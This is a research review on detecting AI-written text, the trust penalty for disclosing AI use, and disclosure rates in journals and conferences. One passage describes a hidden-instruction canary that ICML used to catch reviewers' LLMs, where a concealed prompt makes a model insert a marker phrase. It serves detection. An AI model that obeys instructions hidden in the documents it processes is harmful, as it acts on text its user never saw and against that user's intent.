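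Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, applied GPTZero to the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays written before ChatGPT's release, and they found no evidence that it produced more false positives for international applicants or people who took English tests. By 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme banned AI and made applicants sign a statement that they hadn't used it.

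The 2025 figure was 69% for international applicants and 39% for domestic ones. Much of that gap probably reflects real AI use, so strict enforcement would affect international applicants more, even with an unbiased detector.

### How many of the accused are innocent?

A detector's false positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags. Anyone judging a case needs to know the share of flagged people who are innocent, which also depends on how common AI use is.

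Take 10,000 documents and a detector that catches 80% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. According to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), 1% is the ceiling that Turnitin, one of the most widely used detectors, reports for whole documents. If 20% of the authors used AI, the detector catches 1,600 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the 8,000 others, so about 5% of the accused are innocent. If only 2% used AI, it catches 160 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 9,800. Then 38% of the accused are innocent. In general, if *p* is the share of authors who used AI, *t* the share of AI texts that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, the innocent share of the accused is

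*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*].

So the more people obey a ban, the weaker a flag is as evidence. A very low false positive rate *f* mostly offsets this. At the 0.02% that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, the case with 2% AI use has about 2 innocent people among 162 accused. At the top of their margin of error, 0.11%, there would be about 11 among 171.

The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay. At a 1% false-positive rate, a student who never uses AI and hands in 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They may well not be, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's natural style once will probably do so again. A second flag against the same student is then weaker evidence than it looks.

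Requiring a second detector to agree helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and it also means missing some real AI use. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero labelled as human-written 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. An institution that acts only when both agree would drop more than a fifth of Pangram's cases, whether or not Pangram was right about them.

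Caution about false accusations weakens deterrence because it lowers the chance that someone who hides AI use will face consequences. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI texts, but the institution acts only if it finds further evidence, which it does for 40% of the texts caught. The effective detection rate is then 32%, which is low enough that the worker in the earlier example hides her AI use under both the ban and the disclosure rule.

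### Markers, mistakes and drafts

Organizers can get further evidence by hiding an instruction in a document. Human readers won't notice it, but an LLM may follow it and, for example, include an unusual phrase in whatever it writes. ICML used such a test on its reviewers in 2026. If the organizer picks the phrase at random from a large enough pool, almost nobody will write it by chance. At odds of one in 100 million per review, the chance of even one false match among 75,000 reviews is below 0.1%.

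A match is therefore much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, but it shows only that an LLM processed the marked file and contributed to the text. The phrase could appear in a review that the LLM only polished while it had access to the paper. A missing phrase doesn't rule out LLM use, since the LLM may have ignored the instruction or never seen the file.

AI companies can also watermark their models' output by building a statistical pattern into the choice of words. These watermarks depend on the companies' cooperation and exist only in text generated with the feature switched on (Fortune, 2025).

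Mistakes sometimes reveal AI use without any test, as with the invented citations that judges have found in legal briefs. An invented citation proves that nobody checked the reference, which is enough to show that a certification rule was broken. It is weaker proof of AI use, since people can invent references too.

Experienced readers are less reliable than the best software. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to rate how likely it was that AI had written each essay. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the staff would give the AI essay the higher rating about 70% of the time. This figure depends on GPTZero having labeled the essays correctly.

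Working records, such as notes, drafts and revision history, show how a text was written. Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions consider them alongside any declared AI use and the author's explanation, and treat a detector score as weak evidence. Records are probably most useful for clearing people, because a week of gradual writing and rewriting is hard to reconcile with copying a finished essay from a chatbot, while an author without drafts may simply not have kept any. *Who Wrote This?* distinguishes classifying a text from certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. Only observation does the latter well, which is why supervised exams are still used.

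### Polishing or drafting?

Enforcing a complete ban only requires showing that someone used AI, but if a rule allows some uses, enforcers also need to know what the AI did, and detectors are bad at identifying that.

Saha and colleagues ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews, including human reviews that LLMs had polished for grammar, flow and clarity. In their harder test, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as fully AI-written and GPTZero labelled 3.4%, even though the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts in the reviewer's favour. Pangram's rate ranged from 0.5% to 5.5% depending on which LLM had done the polishing. Pangram also labelled as AI more than 90% of the reviews that an LLM had expanded from a human reviewer's own main points.

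The NeurIPS conference had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, and Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% false positive rate could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That figure assumes every reviewer follows the rules and uses AI to polish their reviews. If 30,000 of the reviews were polished, there would be about 900 wrongful accusations, still far too many for a misconduct procedure.

Many violations of a ban on all AI use would instead go unnoticed, since Pangram classified 74.7% of the AI-polished reviews as human and GPTZero 10.5%. But the reviewers flagged for polishing would have broken the rule.

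Karr and colleagues found much higher detection rates for light editing. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that an LLM had revised without seeing the full article, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Karr and colleagues' instructions allowed freer rewriting than Saha and colleagues' did, which probably explains much of the difference. It also shows that detection rates depend heavily on how much rewriting counts as polishing. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs asked only to polish a review sometimes added new points, especially if the reviewer had attached the paper, so a reviewer who meant to comply can break the rule without noticing.

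Longer documents provide more evidence of AI use. In 2026 NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to its position paper track, 18.4% of the total, after Pangram had flagged a large share of the passages in each. NeurIPS also considered authors' declarations and patterns in their submissions. If a polished paper has 20 passages, each with an independent 3% chance of a false label, the chance that at least half are falsely labelled is about one in ten billion. But passages by one author share a style, so the errors may not be independent, and Saha and colleagues note that they can't test this with their short reviews.

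Newer models may eventually be able to detect whether a person or an AI supplied a text's ideas, as well as its words. In a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified a person as the source of the ideas in 99% of the texts that combined human ideas with AI prose. When people wrote up an AI's ideas in their own words, accuracy among the best closed models ranged from 98% for Fable 5.2 to 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. Enforcing a rule about the source of ideas would currently depend heavily on which model was used.

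### Silence under a disclosure rule

Honest users will report their AI use under a disclosure rule, but a checker still has to find those who don't, and can do so only by comparing the text with the declaration. If a detector flags a paper that declares no AI use, the journal has the same evidence, with the same error rates, as it would under a ban. A false positive may be worse than under a ban for an author who had nothing to declare, because the author is also accused of lying.

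When an author has declared the AI use in question, nobody has to prove it. But if a rule exempts some uses from disclosure, as an earlier Springer Nature policy did for AI copy editing, the journal still has to distinguish polishing from drafting, as ICML does under its limited permission. An author who declares polishing but had the AI draft the paper is even harder to catch, because the declaration already explains why a detector flagged the paper.

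## What does it cost people to admit using AI?

Detectors are poor at showing what an AI did to a text, so a disclosure rule depends mostly on people's willingness to admit using AI. That willingness depends partly on whether they are penalized for admitting it. Most experiments have found a penalty, but a recent experiment in a workplace where nearly everyone uses AI found none.

### Thirteen experiments on trust

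The best-known evidence comes from 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) reports that participants consistently trusted people less if they said they had used AI. The participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. According to EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, the tasks ranged from routine emails and application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements.

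*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The students also trusted the AI-using professor less than one who had a teaching assistant do the grading (Glessmer, 2025), so they weren't simply objecting to the professor delegating the work.

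Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of *legitimacy*, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People still expect human effort in writing and judgment, and a disclosure draws attention to its absence. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) tested this explanation with 94 participants, who imagined working for a warehouse company and read a dismissal letter from its managing director to a colleague. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a drop of about 15%. Participants who saw the disclosure also found his working practices less typical and thought him less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first sense something unusual and then doubt his effort and sincerity, but they didn't vary those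 perceptions separately, so the order is still a conjecture.

Before that experiment, the researchers asked 130 people about a human resources manager who said she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 54 had no concerns about whether this was appropriate.

Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. According to OBHDP (2025), the journal that published the 13 experiments, the loss also held whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not the audience already knew about the AI. That last result suggests that part of the penalty comes from the disclosure itself. Participants also trusted an AI working alone more than a person who admitted using one, so general distrust of machines doesn't explain the penalty. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate,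 but being familiar with AI or using it often made no difference.

### Admitting it or being found out

Trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use, and Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy.

As in the earlier threshold model, that depends on the chance of exposure, *q*. If admitting AI use costs *s* in trust and exposure costs *e*, then admitting it is better only if

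*q* > *s* / *e*.

Suppose people lose 16 points by admitting AI use, as with the professor, and 32 if they are exposed. Admitting is then the better choice if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If they would lose 64 points through exposure, the threshold falls to 25%. For someone who only used AI to polish a text, the chance of exposure may be below even 25%, because Pangram missed most polished reviews and most readers never run a detector.

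The risk of exposure grows over a long relationship. A freelancer who delivers 20 pieces to one client, with a 5% chance of exposure each time, has a 64% chance of being exposed at least once. If admitting AI use reduces the client's trust only once, and exposure reduces it twice as much, she should admit it at the start. But Schilke and Reimann studied first impressions of strangers, so a client of several years might react differently to either admission or exposure.

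This result means that if an institution requires disclosure but doesn't enforce it, the penalty falls on the people who obey. Schilke and Reimann therefore recommend either making disclosure voluntary or enforcing it strictly, for instance with AI detectors, though detectors work poorly on polished text. The researchers also suggest making AI use normal in the workplace so that admitting it carries a smaller penalty.

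### Where the penalty shrinks

Other researchers have found similar penalties. In four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and motivated, and that others do see them that way. In an experiment the software company Atlassian ran with 961 American knowledge workers, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a high-visibility project if the colleague had disclosed AI use.

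Evaluators' own use of AI seems to affect how they judge others who use it. An earlier poster by the same team, Reif, Larrick and Soll's *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes a hiring task with real incentives in which evaluators who did not use AI hired AI users less often. The trade site eWeek reports that the negative views weakened when AI suited the task.

Software engineers provide the clearest comparison because several studies have asked them to judge identical code. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and varied only whether they said another engineer had used AI to write it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer 9% less competent. The whole penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

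Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, then ran a similar test at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to generate code. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code, each with a message stating whether the author had used AI and a label giving the author's rank. The researchers found no penalty for disclosing AI use. The table gives the effect of disclosure in standard deviations so that readers can compare the studies.

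| Who judged | What they rated | Effect of disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Participants reading a dismissal letter (Schilke and Reimann) | trust | −0.46 |
| Engineers who had not adopted AI (Acar and colleagues) | competence | −0.46 |
| Engineers who had adopted AI (Acar and colleagues) | competence | −0.02 |
| Microsoft engineers (Butler and colleagues) | competence | −0.07, not significant |

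Some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the AI statement, since nobody checked whether they had read it. But at least some noticed it, because they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the statement, compared with 7 of 236 on code without it. The test was also sensitive enough to detect another bias, as the same engineers rated identical code lower when the label said its author was junior.

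These results seem to contradict Schilke and Reimann's finding that frequent AI users penalize disclosure as much as anyone. Both could be true if the penalty depends on whether AI use is normal for the task. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may still think it wrong to write a dismissal letter with it, whereas AI-assisted code was ordinary at Microsoft. Schilke and Reimann's theory predicts that the penalty will fade as AI use becomes typical. Engineers can also inspect the code itself, while an employee reading a letter has to guess how much thought went into it.

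As Fourie's model suggests, the penalty also depends on what readers assume about work with no disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers of scientific abstracts speculated about who had written them when there was no disclosure, while a disclosure settled the question and raised trust.

The penalty for disclosure also depends on what the AI did, at least among AI reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 real submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, and replaced only the section describing AI use. Six AI reviewers rated the versions. None gave significantly different ratings when the statement reported help with writing, code or research. All six gave lower ratings when it said that AI had done everything, and three did so when it described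 an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments under the authors' review. In a simulated conference where one such reviewer decides alone, disclosing the agent's work added 8 to 18 percentage points to the rejection rate of papers that would otherwise have been accepted, beyond the changes that re-reviewing alone would cause. The researchers know of no study that has tested human peer reviewers by changing only the AI statement.

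News readers may be less forgiving. UVA Darden describes experiments published in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, in which labeling a story "AI-generated" cut readers' trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, even if it was true. Luca Cian, one of the researchers, now advises newsrooms to explain in detail how AI contributed. But in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, detailed notices lowered readers' trust more than one-line notices did.

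The experiments on trust also come from a small part of the world. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that the experiments it reviews used American, Dutch and British samples, and that the effect went in both directions in advertising. The engineers in the Python experiment worked for a large Chinese company, so the competence penalty, at least, isn't confined to the West.

### Hidden use in ordinary work

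Hidden AI use is common in workplaces with and without rules. The 2025 survey cited earlier, in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing their AI use, is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, including more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Of the employees who used AI, 57% had used it in ways that weren't transparent, meaning they avoided revealing it or presented AI-generated content as their own. These figures include people who did so only rarely. Without them, the 61% falls to 42%.

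The survey also covered AI use that broke policy, such as uploading sensitive company information to a public tool. Such use was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a policy guiding its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues conclude that outright bans may be ineffective.

The survey shows that a lot of hidden AI use continues under bans, but the comparison can't show whether bans reduce it. Almost any use breaks a ban, while workers have fewer rules to break where no policy exists. The percentages also leave out anyone who gave up AI because of the ban. Suppose that 60 of every 100 employees use AI where there is no policy, and that a ban cuts this to 20. Then 33% of the 60, or 20 people, would be misusing it without the ban, compared with 67% of the 20, or about 13 people, with it.

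People keep quiet about AI use for reasons other than fear of the penalty. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100, along with 145 clients. Among those interviewed, 39% disclosed AI use only if the client asked, 22% disclosed it with reassurances, such as saying they had used AI only to brainstorm, and 20% decided case by case. Only 12% routinely volunteered the information, and 7% never disclosed it. Most of those who kept quiet did so because they thought disclosure would be unnecessary or awkward, like telling a boss which program they use for email, and not because they feared the client's reaction.

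The workers also misjudged their clients. Nearly two thirds of the workers believed that clients could recognize AI use most of the time, so they took a client's silence as consent. Clients rated their own ability to spot it at only 3.1 out of 5. About 26% of clients expected workers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 9% of workers said they would. Although 78% of clients would permit AI use, only 66% of workers thought they were allowed to use it.

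### Who avoids permitted uses?

A disclosure rule can also discourage people from using AI. In Almog's image categorization experiment, when the evaluator could see how often workers switched to the AI's answer, the rate fell from 30.5% to 26.2% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The effect persisted even though the workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only expected accuracy. Assuring the evaluator that all the workers had strong records didn't remove it either.

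Almog also let the workers choose which of their qualities the public feedback on their profile would praise. When the feedback would also reveal whether they had relied on AI more than average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled. They seem to have feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of themselves. The fear was reasonable, because when Almog later paid workers to rate one another, they marked each other down slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer. The AI made recommendations about images rather than generating text, but Almog cites similar results for generative AI, including a study in which physicians thought that colleagues who relied on it had weaker clinical skills.

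Guilt may also discourage disclosure. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites research in which students who felt more guilt about AI were less willing both to use it for creative work and to report using it. A declaration form could therefore put off conscientious students while doing little to restrain the others.

Women may be judged more harshly than men for using AI. Dataconomy (2025) reports that in the Python experiment, AI use cut the competence ratings of female engineers by 0.83 points on an 11-point scale. The published averages imply that men's ratings fell by about 0.4 points, so the gap in men's favor grew from about 0.35 points to about 0.77. In a survey described by Fortune (2026), 1,000 British adults judged the same AI-assisted CV more harshly under the name Emily than under the name James.

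A year after the technology company the researchers studied launched an approved AI coding assistant, 41% of its engineers had tried it, but only 31% of the women had, according to the team's article in Harvard Business Review (2025). That gap is consistent with a chilling effect but doesn't establish one. Gillespie and colleagues found no gender difference in AI use at work across their 47 countries. The evidence on junior staff is also mixed. Hwang and colleagues cite studies in which novices suffer more than established professionals when others think they have used AI, but at Microsoft the author's rank made no difference to the effect of the AI statement.

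It is less clear whether non-native writers face a greater penalty, because the experiments that varied the author looked at sex, age and rank rather than first language. They could be penalized more overall even if readers judged every disclosure alike, because they have more reason to use AI for polishing and would have more to disclose. In the admissions data from Isley and colleagues, GPTZero flagged international applicants almost 1.8 times as often as domestic ones. If everyone flagged had disclosed AI use and each disclosure had carried the same penalty, the average penalty per applicant would have been almost 1.8 times as high for international applicants. Exempting language editing would remove some of that burden but make the rule harder to enforce.

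### Can disclosure make people less careful?

Research on conflicts of interest raises the opposite worry, that disclosure may make people feel free to behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate the value of jars of coins they could see only from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict exaggerated more than those who didn't. The estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, so they did worse with the disclosure than without it. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may feel entitled to mislead someone they have warned, and may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

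Later experiments had mixed results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Sah and Loewenstein, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more of them declined when they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased in settings where professional norms put the client first, apparently because it reminded advisers of their duty.

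The equivalent worry for AI is that an author who has declared "AI helped with the literature review" will check the references less carefully. The AI experiments above don't test this, because they measured how audiences react to disclosure, not how people work after disclosing. The parallel may also not be close. Cain and colleagues' advisers earned money by misleading people, whereas most authors gain nothing from an AI's mistakes except the time they save by not checking. The audience in that experiment discounted the advice too little, while in many AI experiments the audience marks down work whose quality hasn't changed.

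The wording of a disclosure might matter more. Leysen and colleagues found that in most AI statements in their ICLR sample, authors say they checked the AI's work, and in most they also take responsibility for it. If Sah's result carries over, writing such a statement could make authors more careful, which is also the idea behind a certification rule. It could equally become a stock phrase authors paste in without checking anything.

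## Do researchers disclose AI use when journals require it?

Some authors paste in stock disclosure statements. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found the same AI statement, word for word, in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026, and overlap in authorship didn't explain the copying. According to the statement, AI was used only to polish the language. Pangram classified the statement itself as AI-written.

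Most journal authors don't disclose AI use, even where the journal requires disclosure. Medical journals that ask every author about AI at submission receive disclosures for a few percent of manuscripts, while at some computer science conferences most authors now disclose AI use.

### From bans to declarations

In January 2023, the *Science* journals banned text, figures and images made by AI tools from submissions. Their editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, announced the ban in an editorial called *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* and said that violations would count as scientific misconduct. In November, he and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, dropped the ban on text. According to He and Bu's summary, the new rule lets authors use AI to help with writing if they clearly declare it.

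Most journals don't accept an AI as an author but let human authors use one if they disclose it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, from the ICMJE, the committee of editors whose recommendations guide many medical journals, explains that a human has to answer for the text because AI can produce authoritative-sounding text that is wrong. ICMJE (2026) gave AI use its own section in its January update. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* examined 97 journals with AI rules. All of them barred AI authors, 96 required disclosure and 93 allowed AI help with writing. They were much more divided on images, with 37 allowing AI-generated images and 39 forbidding them.

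Computer science was quick to adopt disclosure policies, according to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, but by May 2026 only 35 of its 65 leading conferences had one. Of those 35, 21 relied on the same policy from the Association for Computing Machinery. The field's four main societies have barely revised their policies since early 2023, and none specifies what details a disclosure statement should contain.

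### AI use with and without a policy

In February 2026, He and Bu published a large test of journal policies in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They estimated how much AI-written text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published in 5,114 journals from January 2021 to June 2025. They compared journals that had an AI policy, nearly always a disclosure rule, with journals that had none.

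The AI share grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. Average monthly growth, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.042 in journals with a policy and 0.059 in those without, a gap that could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.72). Growth was also similar between the two groups within each broad field, in English-speaking and other countries, and in journals with more and less open access.

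A disclosure rule isn't designed to curb AI use, though He and Bu object in their title that policies "fail to curb the surge". Among journals that allow AI, 96.8% let authors use it for writing and editing, so an author can use it for every paper and still comply. The result is more informative about the chilling effect. If disclosure rules discouraged many authors from using AI, its use should have grown more slowly in journals with those rules, and He and Bu found no sign of that.

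Even this conclusion is shaky, because the researchers know which journals had a policy in January 2025 but not when each one adopted it. A journal that introduced its rule in late 2024 is treated as if it had always had one, and papers take months to appear. Both problems could hide a real effect. Word statistics also can't show whether authors stay within a rule that permits only polishing.

The study can't show whether bans work. Only 27 journals had one, so He and Bu merged them with the disclosure journals before comparing growth rates. Some of the bans also don't make clear whether an author may use a chatbot to correct grammar. The *Annals of Mathematics* does not consider papers "generated using AI products", and the *Journal of Numerical Mathematics* refuses AI-generated papers mainly because a tool can't take responsibility for them.

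One of the two journals that allow AI use without a declaration, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, argues against requiring disclosure because its editors can't screen for AI use consistently.

### One disclosure for every 40 papers

To count disclosures, He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate was 0.01% at the start of 2023 and had reached 0.43% by the first three months of 2025. Two thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so a policy made no obvious difference to disclosure. (That comparison is rough, because some journals publish many more papers than others.)

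The 40-to-1 ratio of AI use to disclosure comes from those three months and is based on very few papers. The full-text sample included only 4,513 papers from all of 2025, so a 0.43% disclosure rate means at most 19 disclosures. Even with 19, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 25 to 65. The sample also leans heavily towards open-access journals, whose papers are easier to download and showed faster growth in AI use.

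The search also missed any disclosures that authors made on a submission form or in a cover letter, but these probably don't explain the gap. A ratio of 40 to 1 at a disclosure rate of 0.43% implies that about 17% of the text was AI-written. If authors had disclosed ten times as often as the search suggests, roughly three quarters of the AI use would still have gone unreported.

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, used the detector Originality.ai on 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*, which requires disclosure. The articles dated from January 2022 to March 2025, and the detector flagged 195 as containing more than 10% AI-generated text. The monthly share of flagged articles rose from zero to 11.3%. Only 15 articles disclosed using an LLM to draft or edit the text, including 6 of the 195 flagged articles (3.1%).

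Some of those flags must be wrong, because Originality.ai flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before LLMs became popular. If it wrongly flagged 1% of articles throughout, about 70 of the 195 were false positives, and the share of the remaining articles that disclosed AI use rises to about 5%. Originality.ai also missed 9 of the 15 articles whose authors had admitted using an LLM, though some of those authors may have used it for less than a tenth of the text.

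### When journals ask at submission

Authors report more AI use when they have to answer a question about it. The 13 JAMA Network journals have required authors to answer one at submission since 2023. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2,257 (2.7%) of the 82,829 manuscripts these journals received between September 2023 and May 2025. The rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over that period, and *Author AI Disclosure*, their later reply to a reader's letter, put it at up to 6%.

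BMJ Group, which publishes *The BMJ*, began requiring authors to disclose AI use in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* that authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 (5.7%) of 25,114 submissions to 49 of its journals. The rate rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October.

At *JAMA Network Open*, authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions, but Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure in only 0.2% of its published articles. The articles they studied include some from before ChatGPT, and they excluded uses such as writing code, but adjusting for both still leaves roughly a sixfold gap. Some declarations may never reach the published article. Wolfrath and colleagues also searched for the names of particular models, so they would have missed an author who thanked "an AI tool". Manuscripts that declared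 AI use may also have been less likely to be published.

Most authors who disclosed AI use had used it for writing. At the BMJ journals, 87% of these authors reported using it to improve their prose, 7.5% to translate, 6.1% to generate data or other output, and 1% to write code. Chatbots accounted for 57% of the tools and writing assistants for 13%. At the JAMA Network, half of the declarations concerned language and editing, 11.8% data analysis and statistics, and 8.2% drafting content. Letters and opinion pieces were more likely than original research to include a declaration.

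Authors who had more reason to want help with English disclosed AI use more often. At the JAMA Network, the rate was higher for corresponding authors from countries where English is not an official language, and highest, at 7.2%, for authors from Taiwan. Language doesn't explain all the variation, since the odds of disclosure at BMJ journals were more than twice as high for submissions from North America as for those from Oceania. The BMJ figures imply a rate of about 7% for Europe and 2% for Oceania. The odds fell by about 1% with each additional author, a small effect in the same direction as Fourie's finding that solo economics papers disclosed more than team papers.

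Disclosure was also associated with worse outcomes at JAMA Network, where manuscripts that editors rejected, or authors withdrew, before peer review were more likely to have declared AI use than those that editors accepted or returned for revision. This doesn't establish that editors penalized disclosure, because less experienced authors may both rely on AI more and submit weaker papers, and the comparison group included authors who used AI without declaring it. Only an experiment that varied just the declaration could separate these explanations, and, as Leysen and colleagues noted, nobody seems to have run one with human reviewers. Whatever the cause, authors who hear about the pattern may choose not to disclose.

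### How far do the forms undercount?

*Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad et al., *JAMA*, 2026) compares the 5.7% of manuscripts that disclosed AI use with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers reported using AI. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the first figure is a share of manuscripts and the others are shares of researchers. A researcher who used a chatbot once last year would count as an AI user in the surveys but may have nothing to declare on any of four papers submitted this year.

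Large teams, however, make it more likely that someone used AI on a paper. The average BMJ submission had nearly nine authors, and one of them fills in the disclosure form for everyone. If each of eight authors had a 10% chance of using AI on a given paper, at least one would have used it on 57% of papers, and the person filling in the form might not know.

The detector results offer a better comparison. Originality.ai flagged 11.3% of *JAMA Network Open* articles in March 2025, and authors declared AI use in 4.2% of submissions across the JAMA Network that May. If submissions contained AI text about as often as published articles did, little more than a third of the users disclosed it, and probably fewer, since many declarations concerned other uses. Asking authors directly therefore seems to elicit far more disclosure than a rule in the instructions to authors, but most use still goes undisclosed.

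### The place and wording of the question

Disclosure rates are much higher at computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, which encouraged authors to write a separate disclosure section. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, authors could disclose in the main text or on a checklist, and 40% of accepted papers did so.

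ICLR 2027 then made the section mandatory. Leysen and colleagues read the statements in 160 randomly drawn submissions, and none reported that the authors had used no AI. One mentioned AI only as part of the method under study. Of the other 159, 61 reported help with writing at most, 37 reported help with code, 37 reported help with the research itself, and 24 reported an AI that did research work largely on its own, such as running experiments.

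Researchers in some fields disclose AI use without much prompting. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked all 152 new preprints in two areas of mathematics during one week in September 2026. He found no statement in 85 of them, a statement that the authors had used no AI in 6, and a report of AI help with language, typesetting or figures in 8. The other 53, or 35%, reported using AI for the mathematics. De Bie emailed the authors to ask for a statement and got 33 replies, several of which promised to add one.

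| Papers | How authors learned that they should disclose | Disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 75,172 journal papers, 2023–25 (He and Bu) | journal's instructions, if it had a policy | 0.1% |
| 7,251 *JAMA Network Open* articles, 2022–25 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | rule requiring a statement in the article | 0.2% |
| 82,829 JAMA Network submissions, 2023–25 (Perlis and colleagues) | compulsory question at submission | 2.7% |
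| 25,114 BMJ submissions, 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | compulsory disclosure at submission | 5.7% |
| 3,216 EMNLP papers, 2025 | checklist or main text | 40% |
| 152 mathematics preprints, 2026 (De Bie) | no prompt before posting | 40% |
| 19,525 ICLR submissions, 2026 | separate section, encouraged | 64% |
| 160 ICLR submissions, 2027 (Leysen and colleagues) | separate section, mandatory | 99% |

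These rates come from different fields and years, so the table can't isolate the effect of the question. Machine learning researchers probably use AI more than doctors do and are probably less embarrassed about it. AI use also grew between 2024 and 2026. The ICLR figures are the closest to a fair comparison, since they come from the same conference a year apart. The mandatory section there coincided with a rise from 64% to 99%.

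Many authors may never see a question about AI use. In an Oxford University Press (OUP) survey described in Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026), 42% of researchers who had published a journal article in the past year remembered the journal asking whether they had used AI, 40% said it hadn't asked, and 18% weren't sure. Among those who had published a book, 52% said they hadn't been asked, as did 61% of those who had applied for grants. By contrast, roughly 85% of the journals in He and Bu's sample required disclosure by October 2025. The survey also covered journals outside that highly ranked group, which may explain some of the gap, but many disclosure rules are probably in instructions that authors never read.

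The answer also depends on what counts as use. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when AI has helped to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript, but not when it has only checked grammar and spelling. A chatbot that corrects a sentence often rewrites it too. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) describes a similar line between copy-editing and text generation. It argues for making comprehensive disclosure the norm now, because AI text may be very hard to tell from human writing within a few years.

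Broad wording, by contrast, can cover too much. A reader of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) commented that the speech-recognition software they use because of a disability is a form of AI, and that they would resent seeing it in the same category as ChatGPT. De Bie warns that in mathematics, "proofreading" can mean checking either the English or the proofs.

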